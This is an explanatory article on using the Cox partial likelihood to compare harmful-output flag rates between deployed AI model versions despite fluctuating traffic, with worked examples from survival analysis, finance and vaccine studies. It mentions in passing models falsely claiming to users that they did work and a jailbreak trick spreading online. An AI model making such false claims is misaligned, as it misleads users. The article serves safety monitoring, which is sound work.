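# Comparing harmful-output rates across deployed AI model versions when total traffic fluctuates: what the Cox partial likelihood can and cannot cancel

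## Why can counts of harmful outputs mislead when traffic changes?

Companies that offer large language models to the public release new models or updates several times a year. Each identifiable release that serves users is a *model version*, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. Every version sometimes produces output that its developer regards as harmful, such as help with a violent crime or a false claim to the user that it did some work. Developers want to know whether a new version does this more often than the old one, and the natural evidence is the record of both versions in real use. But the number of harmful outputs in that record depends on how many people used the model, and for what, as well as on the model itself. The Cox partial likelihood, a statistical method that compares event rates without estimating a time-varying factor they share, can correct for part of this. How much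 it can correct for depends on how the developer released the versions and what it knows about the traffic each one received.

### Logs, turns and flags

A *production log* is a serving system's running record of real use, as opposed to tests. Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) published one in *A Year in LLM Serving*. It covers one platform from April 2025 to April 2026 and contains 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to 9,174 models. Each entry gives the model, an anonymous user number, the request's start and finish times, and the lengths of the input and output in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The published log omits the text of the conversations. To study harm, the developer needs that text, or at least someone's judgment of whether it was harmful.

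The unit of traffic here is the *turn*, one model response to one user message. A long conversation can therefore contain several harmful turns. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, also uses this unit and reports misbehavior per 100,000 assistant turns. Its graders are language models that look for 20 kinds of misbehavior and judge only the last assistant turn of each sampled conversation. A *flagged event*, or flag, is a turn that a classifier, grader or human reviewer has marked as harmful.

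The number of flagged outputs can change because the rule for flagging them changed. Epidemiologists have the same problem with cases of a disease, and the CDC's *Lesson 1*, an introduction to epidemiology from the US public health agency, teaches that a case must be defined before cases are counted. The agency published its first definition of a SARS case on March 21, 2003 and modified it two weeks later, so a count that spans the change mixes cases identified under different definitions. Williams and colleagues guard against this by fixing the grader's instructions before they measure. They also exclude turns from business accounts, employee traffic, temporary chats, API traffic and conversations with file attachments. Any traffic figure compared with those flags has to have the same exclusions.

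### Twice the traffic, twice the flags

Suppose a version draws 20 flags per 100,000 turns, which is within the range that Williams and colleagues found for several kinds of disallowed content. One million turns in a week would give about 200 flags. If traffic doubles, the weekly count rises to about 400, and harmful output appears to have doubled although the model is the same. Counts can also hide an improvement. If the developer releases a version with half the flag rate in the week that traffic doubles, the count stays at about 200.

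A CDC lesson shows the same problem in public health statistics. Pennsylvania had 140,660 births in 2003 and Delaware had 11,264, but Pennsylvania also had a much larger population. Delaware had the higher birth rate, at 13.8 per 1,000 compared with 11.4 in Pennsylvania.

Chatbot traffic is enormous and constantly changing. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's summary *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At one response per message and 20 flags per 100,000 turns, that would make 500,000 flags a day, and a 10% rise in use would add 50,000 more. Existing users contribute to such growth as well as new ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users send 50% more messages per day six months after sign-up. Traffic also varies within a day. *ServeGen*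 (2025), a study of production workloads, found that request rates peaked in the afternoon and dropped sharply in the early morning. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, daily requests climbed through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and fall, and declined into early 2026.

Dividing flags by turns solves these problems if the turns were counted, but it doesn't correct for changes in what users ask for, which are less visible. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, sorted 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot by topic. Programming ranked above games on weekdays but below them at weekends, religion and philosophy ranked higher at night, and programming ranked much higher in January than in September. The classifiers did not record harm, but a version that mostly fixes code has different opportunities to produce harmful outputs from one that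 mostly discusses relationships, even if the two are the same software.

Williams and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They tracked flag rates from week to week while a single version was in service. At the median across categories, the rate varied more within one deployment than it changed from one deployment to the next. For the categories that varied most, the reverse was true. They caution that OpenAI also updated the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, during these periods, so those updates may explain some of the variation. Changes in users' habits surely explain some of it too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a plain-language companion to the paper, lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasons among the reasons past traffic may not match future traffic.

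The amount of text in a turn can also change. In Nixon and colleagues' log, the median output shrank from a few hundred tokens to fewer than one hundred over the year. Shorter outputs leave less room for harmful content, so the rate per turn can drift for this reason too.

### The four-factor model

To separate these influences one needs a way to describe events that arrive one at a time at an uneven pace. A *counting process* is the running total of events up to time t, written N(t). It starts at zero and goes up by one at each flag. The slope it has on average at a given moment is the *intensity*, which *Smooth Neural Point Processes via B-Splines* (2026) defines as a limit:

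λ(t) = lim E[N(t + Δ) − N(t) | history up to t] / Δ, as Δ shrinks to zero.

The intensity is the expected number of new events per unit of time, given what has happened so far. Rasmussen (2018) explains in *Lecture Notes* that a very short interval contains either one event or none, so the expected number of events in that interval is also the probability of an event. For example, an intensity of 210 flags per hour gives a roughly 6% chance of a flag in the next second.

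Events can carry labels, called *marks*. Rasmussen's examples are the magnitude of an earthquake and the type of injury in an accident. Here, the mark is the model version that produced the flag. Each version k has its own intensity, λ_k(t), which is the expected number of flags per unit of time from that version.

We can build up that intensity one factor at a time. Suppose a service has an old version, A, and a new version, B. The *total volume*, V(t), is the number of turns per unit of time that all versions together serve at time t, say one million per hour on a weekday afternoon. Version k's *traffic share*, s_k(t), is the fraction of those turns that it serves. If A has 90% and B has 10%, then V(t) s_k(t) is 900,000 turns per hour for A and 100,000 for B.

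Most turns draw no flag. How many do depends partly on what users are asking, and the *background harm level*, h(t), expresses this as the probability that a turn from the traffic at time t draws a flag when the reference version answers it. Let A be the reference version and let h be 20 per 100,000 in the afternoon. What remains is the difference between the versions. The *rate ratio*, r_k, is the flagged-event rate per turn of version k divided by that of the reference version on the same traffic. For A it is 1 by definition. Let it be 1.5 for B, which means that B draws half as many flags again as A would from identical requests. Multiplied together, the factors give

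λ_k(t) = V(t) · s_k(t) · h(t) · r_k.

The afternoon and the following night might then look like this:

| | Afternoon | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Total volume V, turns per hour | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Background harm level h, per 100,000 turns | 20 | 30 |
| V × h, flags per hour | 200 | 120 |
| Flags per hour from A (share 0.9, ratio 1) | 180 | 108 |
| Flags per hour from B (share 0.1, ratio 1.5) | 30 | 18 |

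Overnight, B's flags fall by 40%, but its flags per 100,000 turns rise from 30 to 45. Someone watching the count would conclude that B had improved, and someone watching the rate would conclude that it had got worse, but B has not changed. The only quantity in the table that stays the same is the ratio between the two bottom rows, which is six to one in both columns.

The product V(t) h(t) is the *shared baseline*, the part of the intensity common to all versions. Lindon and Malek (2022), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, use nearly the same model for errors in ordinary software. Their intensity for each version is the product of a fixed assignment share, an effect of the software version, and a common function of time that absorbs everything else. Splitting that function into V and h leaves the model mathematically unchanged but separates two causes, which is useful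 because a developer can count turns but cannot measure how provocative they are. Letting the share vary with time, instead of fixing it, covers the case where a developer gradually moves traffic to the new version.

The model assumes that r_k does not depend on t, so B is 1.5 times as prone to flags as A at noon and at midnight, on code and on medical questions. It also assumes that h(t) does not depend on k, so both versions face the same mix of requests at any moment. Setting r = 1 for the reference version is only a convention. Doubling h and halving every r would leave all the intensities unchanged, so we can use flags to estimate how the versions compare but not their individual levels. Lindon and Malek note the same of their version effects.

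### What the analyst knows about the traffic

A developer with its complete log knows the total volume and each version's share, so it can work out how many turns each version served and divide the number of flags by the number of turns. In the afternoon, A has 180 flags on 900,000 turns and B has 30 on 100,000. These are rates of 20 and 30 flags per 100,000 turns, so the rate ratio of B to A is 1.5.

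Other analysts know only each version's share of traffic. Logging systems often record when an event occurs but not when it doesn't. Lindon and Malek describe this problem for website sign-ups, where visitors who don't sign up leave no direct trace. A safety team may be in the same position if it receives flagged turns, each with a time and a version, but no count of the harmless ones. It may still know that the router, the component that directs each request to a version, sends 10% of turns to B. That share is the same whether there are one million turns in an hour or 400,000.

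An outsider who collects harmful outputs from users' complaints typically knows neither the total traffic nor each version's share of it. Suppose 180 of the collected outputs come from A and 30 from B, and assume generously that users report both versions equally well. If B served 10% of the turns, its rate of harmful outputs is 1.5 times A's. If it served one seventh, the rates are equal. If it served a quarter, its rate is half of A's. The counts are consistent with all three shares, and collecting a hundred times as many outputs would not help to choose between them.

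### Side by side, or one after the other

Whether the versions face the same V(t) and h(t) at the same time depends on how the new version is released. Sometimes it runs beside the old one, usually in a *canary release*, a trial that sends a small, usually random, part of traffic to the new version. In the canary tests that Lindon and Malek describe, engineers assign users at random to the current software or the candidate and block the candidate if it does significantly worse. Lindon and Malek compare another kind of online experiment, which compares how many visitors sign up or buy something, to a test that the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1947. In Wald's test, an original and a modified firearm fire at a target simultaneously in gusty wind. Nobody has to measure the wind, because each gust affects both shots. A canary release has the same advantage, because a swing in traffic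 reaches both versions at once.

*Concurrent versions*, which serve traffic during the same period, also occur without a trial. On Nixon and colleagues' platform, the number of models in use on a given day grew from fewer than 100 to a peak of more than 400. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1 dominated the early months, and Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 became prominent later.

In the other pattern, the new version replaces the old one on release day, so the old version's share of traffic drops from 1 to 0. Williams and colleagues' data follow this pattern. They sampled GPT-5 conversations up to November 11, 2025, GPT-5.1 conversations from November 12 to December 9, and GPT-5.2 conversations from December 11, and never sampled two versions on the same day. Suppose the old version draws 200 flags on a million turns in its last week and the new one draws 300 on a million turns in its first. The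 new version may be 1.5 times as harmful, or users may have brought requests that were 1.5 times as likely to produce harmful outputs. Even a perfect count of turns would not distinguish between these explanations.

So an analyst who wants to estimate r_k must separate it from three other factors. The total volume is sometimes recorded and the shares often are, but the background harm level almost never is. The analyst therefore needs to know which of these factors can be removed without measuring them.

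## How does the Cox partial likelihood remove a shared baseline?

David Cox introduced the method in *Regression Models and Life-Tables* (1972) to compare how long people or machines in different groups last before they fail, where a failure can be a death, a relapse or a breakdown. The risk of failure usually changes over time in an unknown way, but Cox assumed that each group's risk follows the same pattern, multiplied by a constant for that group. The shared baseline in a deployment log is such a pattern.

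Cox's worked example was a trial of 42 leukemia patients in remission, half of whom received the drug 6-MP. All 21 patients in the control group relapsed within 23 weeks. Nine of those on the drug relapsed, and the other 12 were still in remission when doctors last observed them. A fair comparison has to include those 12 patients, although nobody knows whether or when they relapsed.

### Dividing out the baseline

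Cox described each patient by a *hazard*, the rate at which failures occur at time t among those who have not yet failed. It is the intensity of an event that can happen to each patient only once. For patient i he wrote

λ_i(t) = λ₀(t) · exp(β z_i).

The factor λ₀(t) is the *baseline hazard*, which is the same for all patients and can be any function of time. The factor exp(β z_i) depends on the patient. If z_i is 0 for patients on the drug and 1 for controls, then exp(β) is the hazard of the controls divided by that of the drug group, which is what we want to estimate.

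Take a very short interval of length dt. A patient who is still in remission and under observation relapses during it with probability

λ₀(t) · exp(β z_i) · dt.

The *risk set* consists of everyone who could have relapsed at that moment. It leaves out patients who relapsed earlier and patients whom the doctors no longer observe. Two relapses in the same tiny interval are so improbable that we can ignore them, so the probability that somebody relapses is the sum of the individual probabilities:

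λ₀(t) · dt · Σ exp(β z_l), summed over all patients l in the risk set.

Now suppose that a relapse did occur at time t. To find the probability that it was patient i who relapsed, we divide that patient's probability by the sum:

[λ₀(t) · dt · exp(β z_i)] / [λ₀(t) · dt · Σ exp(β z_l)] = exp(β z_i) / Σ exp(β z_l).

The baseline hazard multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of each factor in the Cox partial likelihood, so it cancels. *Gone with the Record* (2022), a mathematical treatment of event histories, attributes the cancellation to everyone in the risk set sharing the same time-dependent factor. That factor governs whether any relapse happens at time t, but it no longer matters once we take the relapse as given and ask only who had it.

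In week 7 of the leukemia trial, for example, one patient relapsed. The risk set contained 17 patients on the drug and 12 controls. If the two hazards were equal, the chance that the relapsing patient was on the drug was 17/29, or 59%. If the controls' hazard was five times as high, the chance was 17/(17 + 5 × 12), or 22%. The patient was on the drug, which by itself is mild evidence for a smaller difference between the groups. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether week 7 was a dangerous week for leukemia patients in general.

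The *partial likelihood* is the product of these probabilities over all the observed relapses. It depends only on β, and the estimate is the value of β that maximizes it. For the leukemia data the estimate was 1.65, so the controls relapsed at about 5.2 times the rate of the patients on the drug (95% confidence interval about 2.2 to 13.5).

### What the gaps between events could add

The partial likelihood ignores how much time passes between failures. Cox argued that a stretch without failures gives no information about β if the baseline can be any function, because the baseline might have been zero then. He conceded that allowing any function is a severe requirement, since it would be reasonable to assume that risk changes fairly smoothly, but he expected the loss of information to be slight. It was slight in the leukemia trial, where an analysis that assumed a constant baseline gave an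 interval of about 2.3 to 11.4 for the ratio, only somewhat narrower than the partial likelihood interval.

Dennis Lindley, another statistician, was less comfortable with this in the discussion published with the paper. He imagined one patient who fails at time 1 and another, in the other group, who has not failed when observation ends at time 2. If ψ is the ratio of the first patient's hazard to the second's, the partial likelihood is ψ/(1 + ψ). It would be the same if the second patient had survived to time 200, though Lindley thought the longer survival should surely count for something. With a constant baseline, his calculation gives ψ/(2 + ψ) for survival to time 2 and ψ/(200 + ψ) for survival to time 200. Cox agreed that the gaps between failures contain information for any specific baseline, but left open whether it was worth recovering.

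Lindley's objection is weaker for chatbot traffic. A long gap between flags at 4 a.m. mostly reflects low traffic while people are asleep, so an analyst who doesn't know the traffic volume can learn little from the gap about how two versions differ.

### Why the likelihood is called partial

Cox at first described his product as a conditional likelihood, meaning the probability of some data given other data. Jack Kalbfleisch and R. L. Prentice questioned this in the discussion. Each factor in the product is conditional on the risk set at that moment, which depends on who failed before. Reid explains in *On Partial Likelihood* that because these conditions overlap, the product is not the conditional probability of any single set of data.

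Cox responded in 1975 with a paper that gave the method its present name. He treated the data as a sequence X₁, S₁, X₂, S₂ and so on. In the survival setting, X_j covers everything up to and including the time of the jth failure, and S_j is the identity of the subject who failed. The probability of the complete data then splits into two products:

Π f(x_j | everything before) × Π f(s_j | x_j and everything before).

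The partial likelihood keeps only the product for the identities. Reid recounts that Cox wanted the discarded product to contain no important information about the parameter of interest, and the retained product to depend as little as possible on other unknowns. In a deployment log, X_j includes the time of a flag, and S_j is the version whose output was flagged.

Kalbfleisch and Prentice's objection mostly disappears for model versions, because a flagged version normally stays in service, whereas a patient who dies leaves the risk set. If the traffic shares follow a fixed schedule and the traffic does not react to which version was flagged, then the version labels are independent given the times of the flags. The product of their probabilities is therefore an ordinary conditional likelihood.

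### Subjects that fail repeatedly

Cox's patients could each relapse only once in the data, whereas a model version may draw thousands of flags. Andersen and Gill (1982), in *Cox's Regression Model for Counting Processes*, extended the method to events that recur. One of their reasons was a practical study of admissions to psychiatric hospitals among women giving birth, in which the same woman could be admitted several times. They replaced the hazard with the intensity of a counting process,

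λ_i(t) = Y_i(t) · λ₀(t) · exp(β Z_i(t)),

where Y_i(t) is 1 while subject i is under observation and 0 otherwise. The division works as before, because nothing in it required a subject to leave after one event.

The subject's characteristics Z_i(t) may now change over time and may depend on earlier events. They only have to be *predictable*, which means that the history up to just before time t determines their value at t. *Understanding Cox's regression model* (Gill, 1982) gives the example of a drug that doctors stop early because of side effects. The analysis remains valid because the patient's treatment status just before each event is on record. Likewise, engineers may cut a new version's traffic share after an alarming flag if the analyst uses the share that applied just before each flag.

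Gill also explains why the estimate converges to the right value. Let p be the model's probability that the next flag will come from version B. A running score rises by 1 − p whenever a flag comes from B and falls by p whenever one comes from A. If p is correct, the expected change at each flag is p × (1 − p) − (1 − p) × p = 0, whether flags arrive every second or once a day. A running total whose expected change is always zero is called a *martingale*. With a wrong rate ratio, the score tends to drift away from zero, and the partial likelihood estimate is the ratio that makes the final score exactly zero. Lindon and Malek's sequential tests rely on the same cancellation.

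The proofs in Andersen and Gill's 1981 preprint, *Cox's regression model for counting processes*, apply as the number of subjects grows, and they assume, among other things, that averages over the subjects converge. In deployment logs the subjects are model versions, and a canary release may have only two, however many flags they receive. Analyzing such a release therefore requires a theorem for a fixed number of subjects observed for a long time, which the work on stock-market orders described below provides.

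### Estimating the baseline gives the same answer

An analyst could estimate the baseline together with β instead of cancelling it. If the baseline is completely free to vary, this gives the partial likelihood again. Gill sketches Søren Johansen's proof.

Divide time into tiny intervals. Let b be the baseline's contribution in one of them, λ₀(t)dt, and let W be the sum of exp(β z_l) over the risk set. The number of events in the interval approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, with mean bW. If subject i has an event in the interval, the likelihood of this is

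b W · exp(−b W) × exp(β z_i) / W.

The part before the multiplication sign is the probability that one event occurs, and the rest is the probability that it was subject i's. For a given β, the whole expression is largest when b = 1/W, which turns the first part into exp(−1), a constant. In an interval with no event, the likelihood is exp(−bW), which is largest when b = 0, where it equals 1. So only the probabilities of which subject had each event still depend on β, and their product is the partial likelihood.

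Statisticians call the result of such a maximization a *profile likelihood*. Norman Breslow proposed a version of this argument in the discussion of Cox's paper, using a separate constant hazard for each gap between failures. Cox replied that likelihoods with so many unknown parameters are known to be dangerous. Reid points out that profile likelihoods can be too sharply peaked when there are many such parameters, which makes estimates look more precise than they are. The Cox model turned out to be an exception. According to Reid, its estimate is also as precise, in large samples, as any can be when the baseline is left unspecified. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (2020), a guide for medical researchers, confirms that analysts can obtain standard errors and test statistics from the partial likelihood in the usual way.

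The baseline estimate is much less useful. It consists of spikes at the events and zeros everywhere else, so only its running total is informative. The method is therefore a poor way to tell whether users are making more dangerous requests than last month.

### Stock-market orders with a shared level of activity

The closest existing model to the one needed here comes from finance. A *limit order book* lists the offers to buy and sell a stock on an exchange. Traders can add an offer (a limit order), cancel one, or trade immediately at the best available price (a market order). All of this activity rises and falls together. It is typically high after the market opens and before it closes, lower in the middle of the day, and can jump suddenly when news arrives. *Analyzing order flows in limit order books with ratios of Cox-type intensities* (Muni Toke and Yoshida, 2019) examines how the state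 of the book affects the kind of order that comes next, without having to model those swings.

They gave each type of order, i, the intensity

λ_i(t) = λ₀(t) · exp(Σ_j a_ij X_j(t)).

Here λ₀(t) is the unobserved activity of the whole market, the X_j(t) are observable features of the book, and a_ij is the effect of feature j on orders of type i. The probability that an order arriving at time t is of type i is its share of the total intensity:

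p_i(t) = λ_i(t) / Σ_m λ_m(t) = exp(Σ_j θ_ij X_j(t)) / Σ_m exp(Σ_j θ_mj X_j(t)).

Market activity has cancelled out of the probabilities. Adding the same amount to every type's effect would not change them either, so the effects a_ij now appear only as differences from a reference type, θ_ij = a_ij − a_0j. To estimate these differences, Muni Toke and Yoshida sum log p_i(t) over all the orders that arrived, with i set to each order's type, and choose the values of θ that maximize this sum, which is the logarithm of the partial likelihood.

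Two versions of a theorem establish that the estimates converge on the true values and have approximately normal errors as the observation period grows. The first requires the baseline and the features to be stationary (their statistical behavior does not change over time) and events far apart in time to be nearly independent. The second treats each trading day as a repetition of the same random process, so activity may follow a daily pattern. Both also require the features to vary enough while orders are arriving for the data to distinguish their effects.

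A growing chatbot service would not strictly meet either set of conditions, because its traffic changes from month to month. This hardly matters for the simplest comparison of two versions. If each version's share of traffic is constant, each flag has the same probability of coming from B, and the estimate improves as flags accumulate, whether or not total traffic is growing.

#### Simulated and real orders

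Muni Toke and Yoshida first tested the estimator on simulated data. They made the baseline irregular by taking it from a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. With their settings, each event set off half an additional event on average. There were two types of order and one feature, which switched at random between −1 and 1. The true θ was 1.5, so one type was about 4.5 times as frequent as the other when the feature was 1, and the ratio reversed when it was −1. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, with roughly 2,600 orders per run on average. The errors in the estimates followed the normal distribution that the theorem predicts, although the estimator did not use the baseline.

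In another simulation, the cancellation helped estimation converge much more often. The model had three types of order, two features and a more complicated Hawkes baseline, with ten unknown parameters in total. Estimating all ten at once converged in only 10 of 197 attempts. Estimating the ratios first and using them to help find the remaining parameters converged in 192 of 202.

They then applied the model to more than a billion orders for 36 stocks on the Paris exchange, covering most of 2015. In one application, they estimated whether the next trade would take place at the buyers' or the sellers' quoted price, based on the balance between the two sides of the order book. They fitted the model separately by stock and month, 390 times in all, and the fitted probabilities closely followed the observed frequencies. A version that also used the direction of the previous trade and the gap between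 the two prices, calibrated on the preceding trading day, correctly predicted about 85% of some 54 million trades. Predicting that each trade would repeat the direction of the previous one was right more than 80% of the time, and two Hawkes models were right about 73% to 80% of the time.

The simulations are more relevant than the Paris results to comparing AI model versions, because they show that the estimator recovers a known ratio under a random, bursty baseline. The Paris results show that the model predicts well, but the true effects in a real market are unknown. Muni Toke and Yoshida also assume that every type of order shares the same background activity, which good predictions do not prove. Where the background patterns differ, they suggest adding features to the model to represent the differences.

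### From order types to model versions

To carry the method over, treat each model version as a type of order and each flag as the arrival of one. The risk set is the set of versions serving traffic at that moment. If a flag occurs at time t, the probability that it came from version k is that version's intensity divided by the sum over all versions:

V(t) h(t) s_k(t) r_k / Σ_j V(t) h(t) s_j(t) r_j = s_k(t) r_k / Σ_j s_j(t) r_j.

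The total volume and the background harm level both cancel, so the analyst doesn't need to know either. The traffic shares remain as known multipliers. This is why B produced one in seven flags both in the afternoon and at night in the earlier example.

Suppose two versions, A and B, each serve half of the traffic, and let R be the rate ratio of B to A. Three flags arrive, from A, then B, then A. The first comes during a busy afternoon when the shared baseline is 200 flags per hour, so A's intensity is 100 and B's is 100R. The probability that this flag comes from A is

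100 / (100 + 100R) = 1 / (1 + R).

The second comes at night, when the baseline is 20. The probability that it comes from B is 10R / (10 + 10R), or R/(1 + R). By the third flag the baseline has jumped to 500 because a method for tricking the models has spread on social media. The probability that A produces this flag is 250 / (250 + 250R), which is again 1/(1 + R). The partial likelihood is the product of the three:

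L(R) = 1/(1 + R) × R/(1 + R) × 1/(1 + R) = R / (1 + R)³.

The partial likelihood peaks where the slope of its logarithm, log R − 3 log(1 + R), is zero. This gives 1/R = 3/(1 + R), so R = 1/2. B's estimated flag rate is half of A's, as expected, since B had one flag and A had two on equal traffic.

| Rate ratio R | Partial likelihood R / (1 + R)³ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.148 |
| 1 | 0.125 |
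| 2 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.023 |

Three flags are too few to tell which version is more harmful. The likelihood at R = 1, where the two are equally harmful, is 84% of its maximum, and it is still half the maximum if B is twice as harmful as A.

The same formula appeared in the 1972 discussion of Cox's paper. The statistician F. Downton considered pairs of specimens, one given treatment A and the other treatment B, where we record only which fails first. With three pairs, if B's specimen fails first in one of them, the likelihood is again R/(1 + R)³. Each pair may have its own failure rate, just as each flag here has its own baseline. Downton noted that the test of whether the treatments are equal is then the sign test, which in effect checks whether a coin is fair.

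The method can also account for the kind of harm. Muni Toke and Yoshida (2020), in *Marked point processes and intensity ratios for limit order book modeling*, add a label to each order, such as whether it moved the price. They estimate which type of order arrives and then, separately, which label it has. The equivalent for model versions would be to estimate which version produced a flagged output and then, separately, whether the flag was for, say, dangerous instructions or a false claim. This could show that two versions with equal overall rates produce different mixtures of harm.

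A literature search found no published use of this estimator on language-model logs, but the search was too brief to rule one out. Lindon and Malek's work on errors in canary releases of ordinary software is closer to this subject than the financial models are.

### Conditions for the cancellation

The shared baseline can be random, jump suddenly and depend on past events. In their 2020 paper, Muni Toke and Yoshida require little more than that it is never negative and that it is predictable in the sense described above. But it must multiply every version's intensity by the same amount. Any factor that does so cancels out of the comparison, including factors a developer might want to measure. Cox noted in his reply to Kalbfleisch and Prentice that a time-dependent variable with the same value for everyone becomes part of the baseline. For example, if a developer puts a new safety filter in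 front of both versions and it blocks half of the harmful outputs from each, the number of flags will halve but the estimate of R will stay the same.

A change that affects only one version does not cancel. Suppose A and B are equally harmful on the same requests, except that the trick that spreads on social media works only on B and doubles its flag rate. During that period, the partial likelihood will give an estimate of R near 2. A single conversation can also start a burst. A user who gets a harmful answer from B may keep asking for more, and if the service keeps each conversation on one version, all the additional flags will come from B. The simulation with a Hawkes baseline does not test this case, because its bursts raised both types of order together.

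The formula must use the traffic shares from just before each flag. Suppose B has half the traffic, draws a serious flag, and loses all its traffic within a second. The correct share for that flag is one half. If an analyst instead uses B's share from just after the flag, which is zero, the formula will assign zero probability to a flag that occurred.

Finally, no two events may occur at exactly the same moment, because the derivation uses the probability that a single event came from one version rather than the other. This excludes some product features, such as an interface that shows the user answers from both versions side by side, where one request may produce two flags at once.

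Flags that share a recorded time are a smaller problem. In Cox's survival data, ties complicate the calculation because each failure shrinks the risk set, so the order of failures matters. But a version stays in the risk set after a flag, so the order of flags within a recorded second does not matter if the traffic shares are constant during that second. Muni Toke and Yoshida note that their method works with coarse timestamps because it does not use the time between trading orders. *Introduction to Relational Event Modelling* (2026), which applies the same likelihood to interactions within social networks, says the order of events is enough even when their times are missing. For deployment logs, this is true only if the analyst can still tell which traffic shares applied to each flag.

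## What must be known about each version's share of the traffic?

The total volume and the background harm level cancel out of the comparison, but the traffic shares do not. When a flag arrives, the probability that it came from version k is

s_k r_k / Σ_j s_j r_j.

The share and the rate ratio appear here only as a product. If an analyst replaces the true shares with any other set of nonzero shares, some set of rate ratios will keep the products in the same proportions and fit the flags equally well. The rate ratios are therefore *not identifiable* from the flags alone.

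A heavily used safe version and a rarely used harmful one can therefore draw the same number of flags. Suppose A serves 80% of turns and draws 10 flags per 100,000, while B serves 20% and draws 40. In every million turns, each version draws 80 flags. Two equally harmful versions that each served half the traffic would also split the flags evenly.

A developer that wants to know which version accounts for more of the harmful output, perhaps to decide which one to patch first, needs only the product of each version's traffic share and harmful-output rate, which it can compare by counting flags. To find out which version is more prone to harm, the developer also needs the shares from another source.

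### Adding the share as an offset

With two versions, let s be B's share of the turns and R the rate ratio of B to A. The probability that a flag comes from B is

p = sR / (sR + 1 − s).

Dividing p by 1 − p gives the odds that a flag comes from B:

p / (1 − p) = R × s / (1 − s).

So the odds for a flag are the odds for a turn, multiplied by the rate ratio. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes an addition:

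log[p / (1 − p)] = log[s / (1 − s)] + log R.

This is a logistic regression, the standard model for outcomes with two possible values, and log R is the only unknown in it. The term log[s / (1 − s)] is an *offset*, a known quantity that the analyst enters rather than estimates. Most statistical software accepts offsets.

If x of n flags come from B and the share is constant, the partial likelihood is pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, which is largest when p = x/n. The estimate is therefore

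R = [x / (n − x)] / [s / (1 − s)].

Suppose 200 flags arrive during a canary release and 40 of them come from B, which serves 10% of the turns. The odds that a flag comes from B are 40/160 = 0.25, and the odds that a turn does are 0.1/0.9 = 0.111, so the estimated rate ratio is 0.25/0.111 = 2.25. Dividing B's 20% share of the flags by its 10% share of the turns gives 2 instead, because that compares B with the average of all traffic, including B's own turns.

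The offset also changes how flags should divide if the versions are equal. Lindon and Malek test for equality by checking whether events divide between versions in the same proportions as the traffic, which here would mean 20 flags from B and 180 from A. In one of their simulations, a new software version receives 20% of the units and has an error rate about 4.5 times that of the old one. By the formula above, it produces 53% of the errors.

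With more than two versions, the same calculation works for each one against the reference version. If the shares change during the comparison, the analyst should use the shares in effect when each flagged turn occurred, which may be well before a reviewer marked it.

### What happens if the share is wrong

Suppose the analyst believes that B serves 12% of the turns when it really serves 10%. The odds for a turn become 0.12/0.88 = 0.136, and the estimated ratio falls from 2.25 to 1.83. The same 40 flags out of 200 give quite different answers depending on the share:

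| Assumed share of turns for B | Odds that a turn comes from B | Estimated rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.087 | 2.88 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 2.25 |
| 12% | 0.136 | 1.83 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 1.00 |

Overstating a version's share makes that version look safer, because its flags seem to come from more turns.

Collecting more flags doesn't correct an error in the traffic share. If 4,000 of 20,000 flags came from B, an analyst who wrongly put B's share of traffic at 12% would report a ratio of 1.83, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.77 to 1.90. The true ratio of 2.25 would be far outside that interval.

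An error in B's share biases the estimate more when the canary is smaller. Suppose the analyst overstates the share by one percentage point. The estimate falls by about 4% if B serves half of the turns, by about 10% if B serves 10%, and by half if B serves only 1%. Developers therefore need to measure the share most carefully in small canaries, which they like because few users suffer if the new version is bad.

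### The same calculation for vaccines

Epidemiologists have used this estimator for decades to measure how well vaccines work. They call it the *screening method*. It requires only the proportion of cases who had been vaccinated (PCV) and the proportion of the population who had been vaccinated (PPV). Vaccine effectiveness, VE, is the percentage by which vaccination reduces the rate of disease, and the formula is

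VE = 1 − [PCV / (1 − PCV)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV].

The part after "1 −" is the odds of vaccination among cases divided by the odds of vaccination in the population. This is the rate ratio R, with vaccinated people in place of version B and cases in place of flags. For example, if 60% of a population is vaccinated but only 30% of cases are, the ratio is 0.429/1.5 = 0.286 and effectiveness is 71%.

Horváth, Ferenci and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Monitoring of the Effectiveness of Six COVID-19 Vaccines*, derive the formula from the usual definition of effectiveness. They divide the infection rate among the vaccinated, I_V/N_V, by the rate among the unvaccinated, I_U/N_U, and rearrange the result as (I_V/I_U) × (N_U/N_V). The first ratio depends only on the cases and the second only on the population, so neither requires the health records of people who did not fall ill. They then fit the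 model as a logistic regression with vaccine coverage as the offset, as the statistician C. Paddy Farrington suggested in 1993.

This separation is useful where nobody can combine the two sets of records. In Germany, data protection rules prevented officials from linking reported COVID-19 cases to the vaccination database. The national public health institute still published regular estimates of vaccine effectiveness from July 2021 to March 2023, as Perumal, Schönfeld and Wichmann (2024) describe in *Application of the screening method for estimating COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness*. They recommend treating such results as rough guidance only. Similarly, an AI developer's safety team could hold the flagged conversations while an infrastructure team supplied only the traffic shares.

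#### A check against cohort studies

Horváth and colleagues applied the screening method to six COVID-19 vaccines in Hungary in 2021 and compared their results with those of *cohort studies*, which follow vaccinated and unvaccinated people and count infections in each group. One cohort study covered the last 18 weeks of the year. Like the screening method, it found high initial effectiveness for all six vaccines, followed by a decline that varied with age. An earlier cohort study also had similar results, although it overlapped with the period of the screening estimates by only a few weeks.

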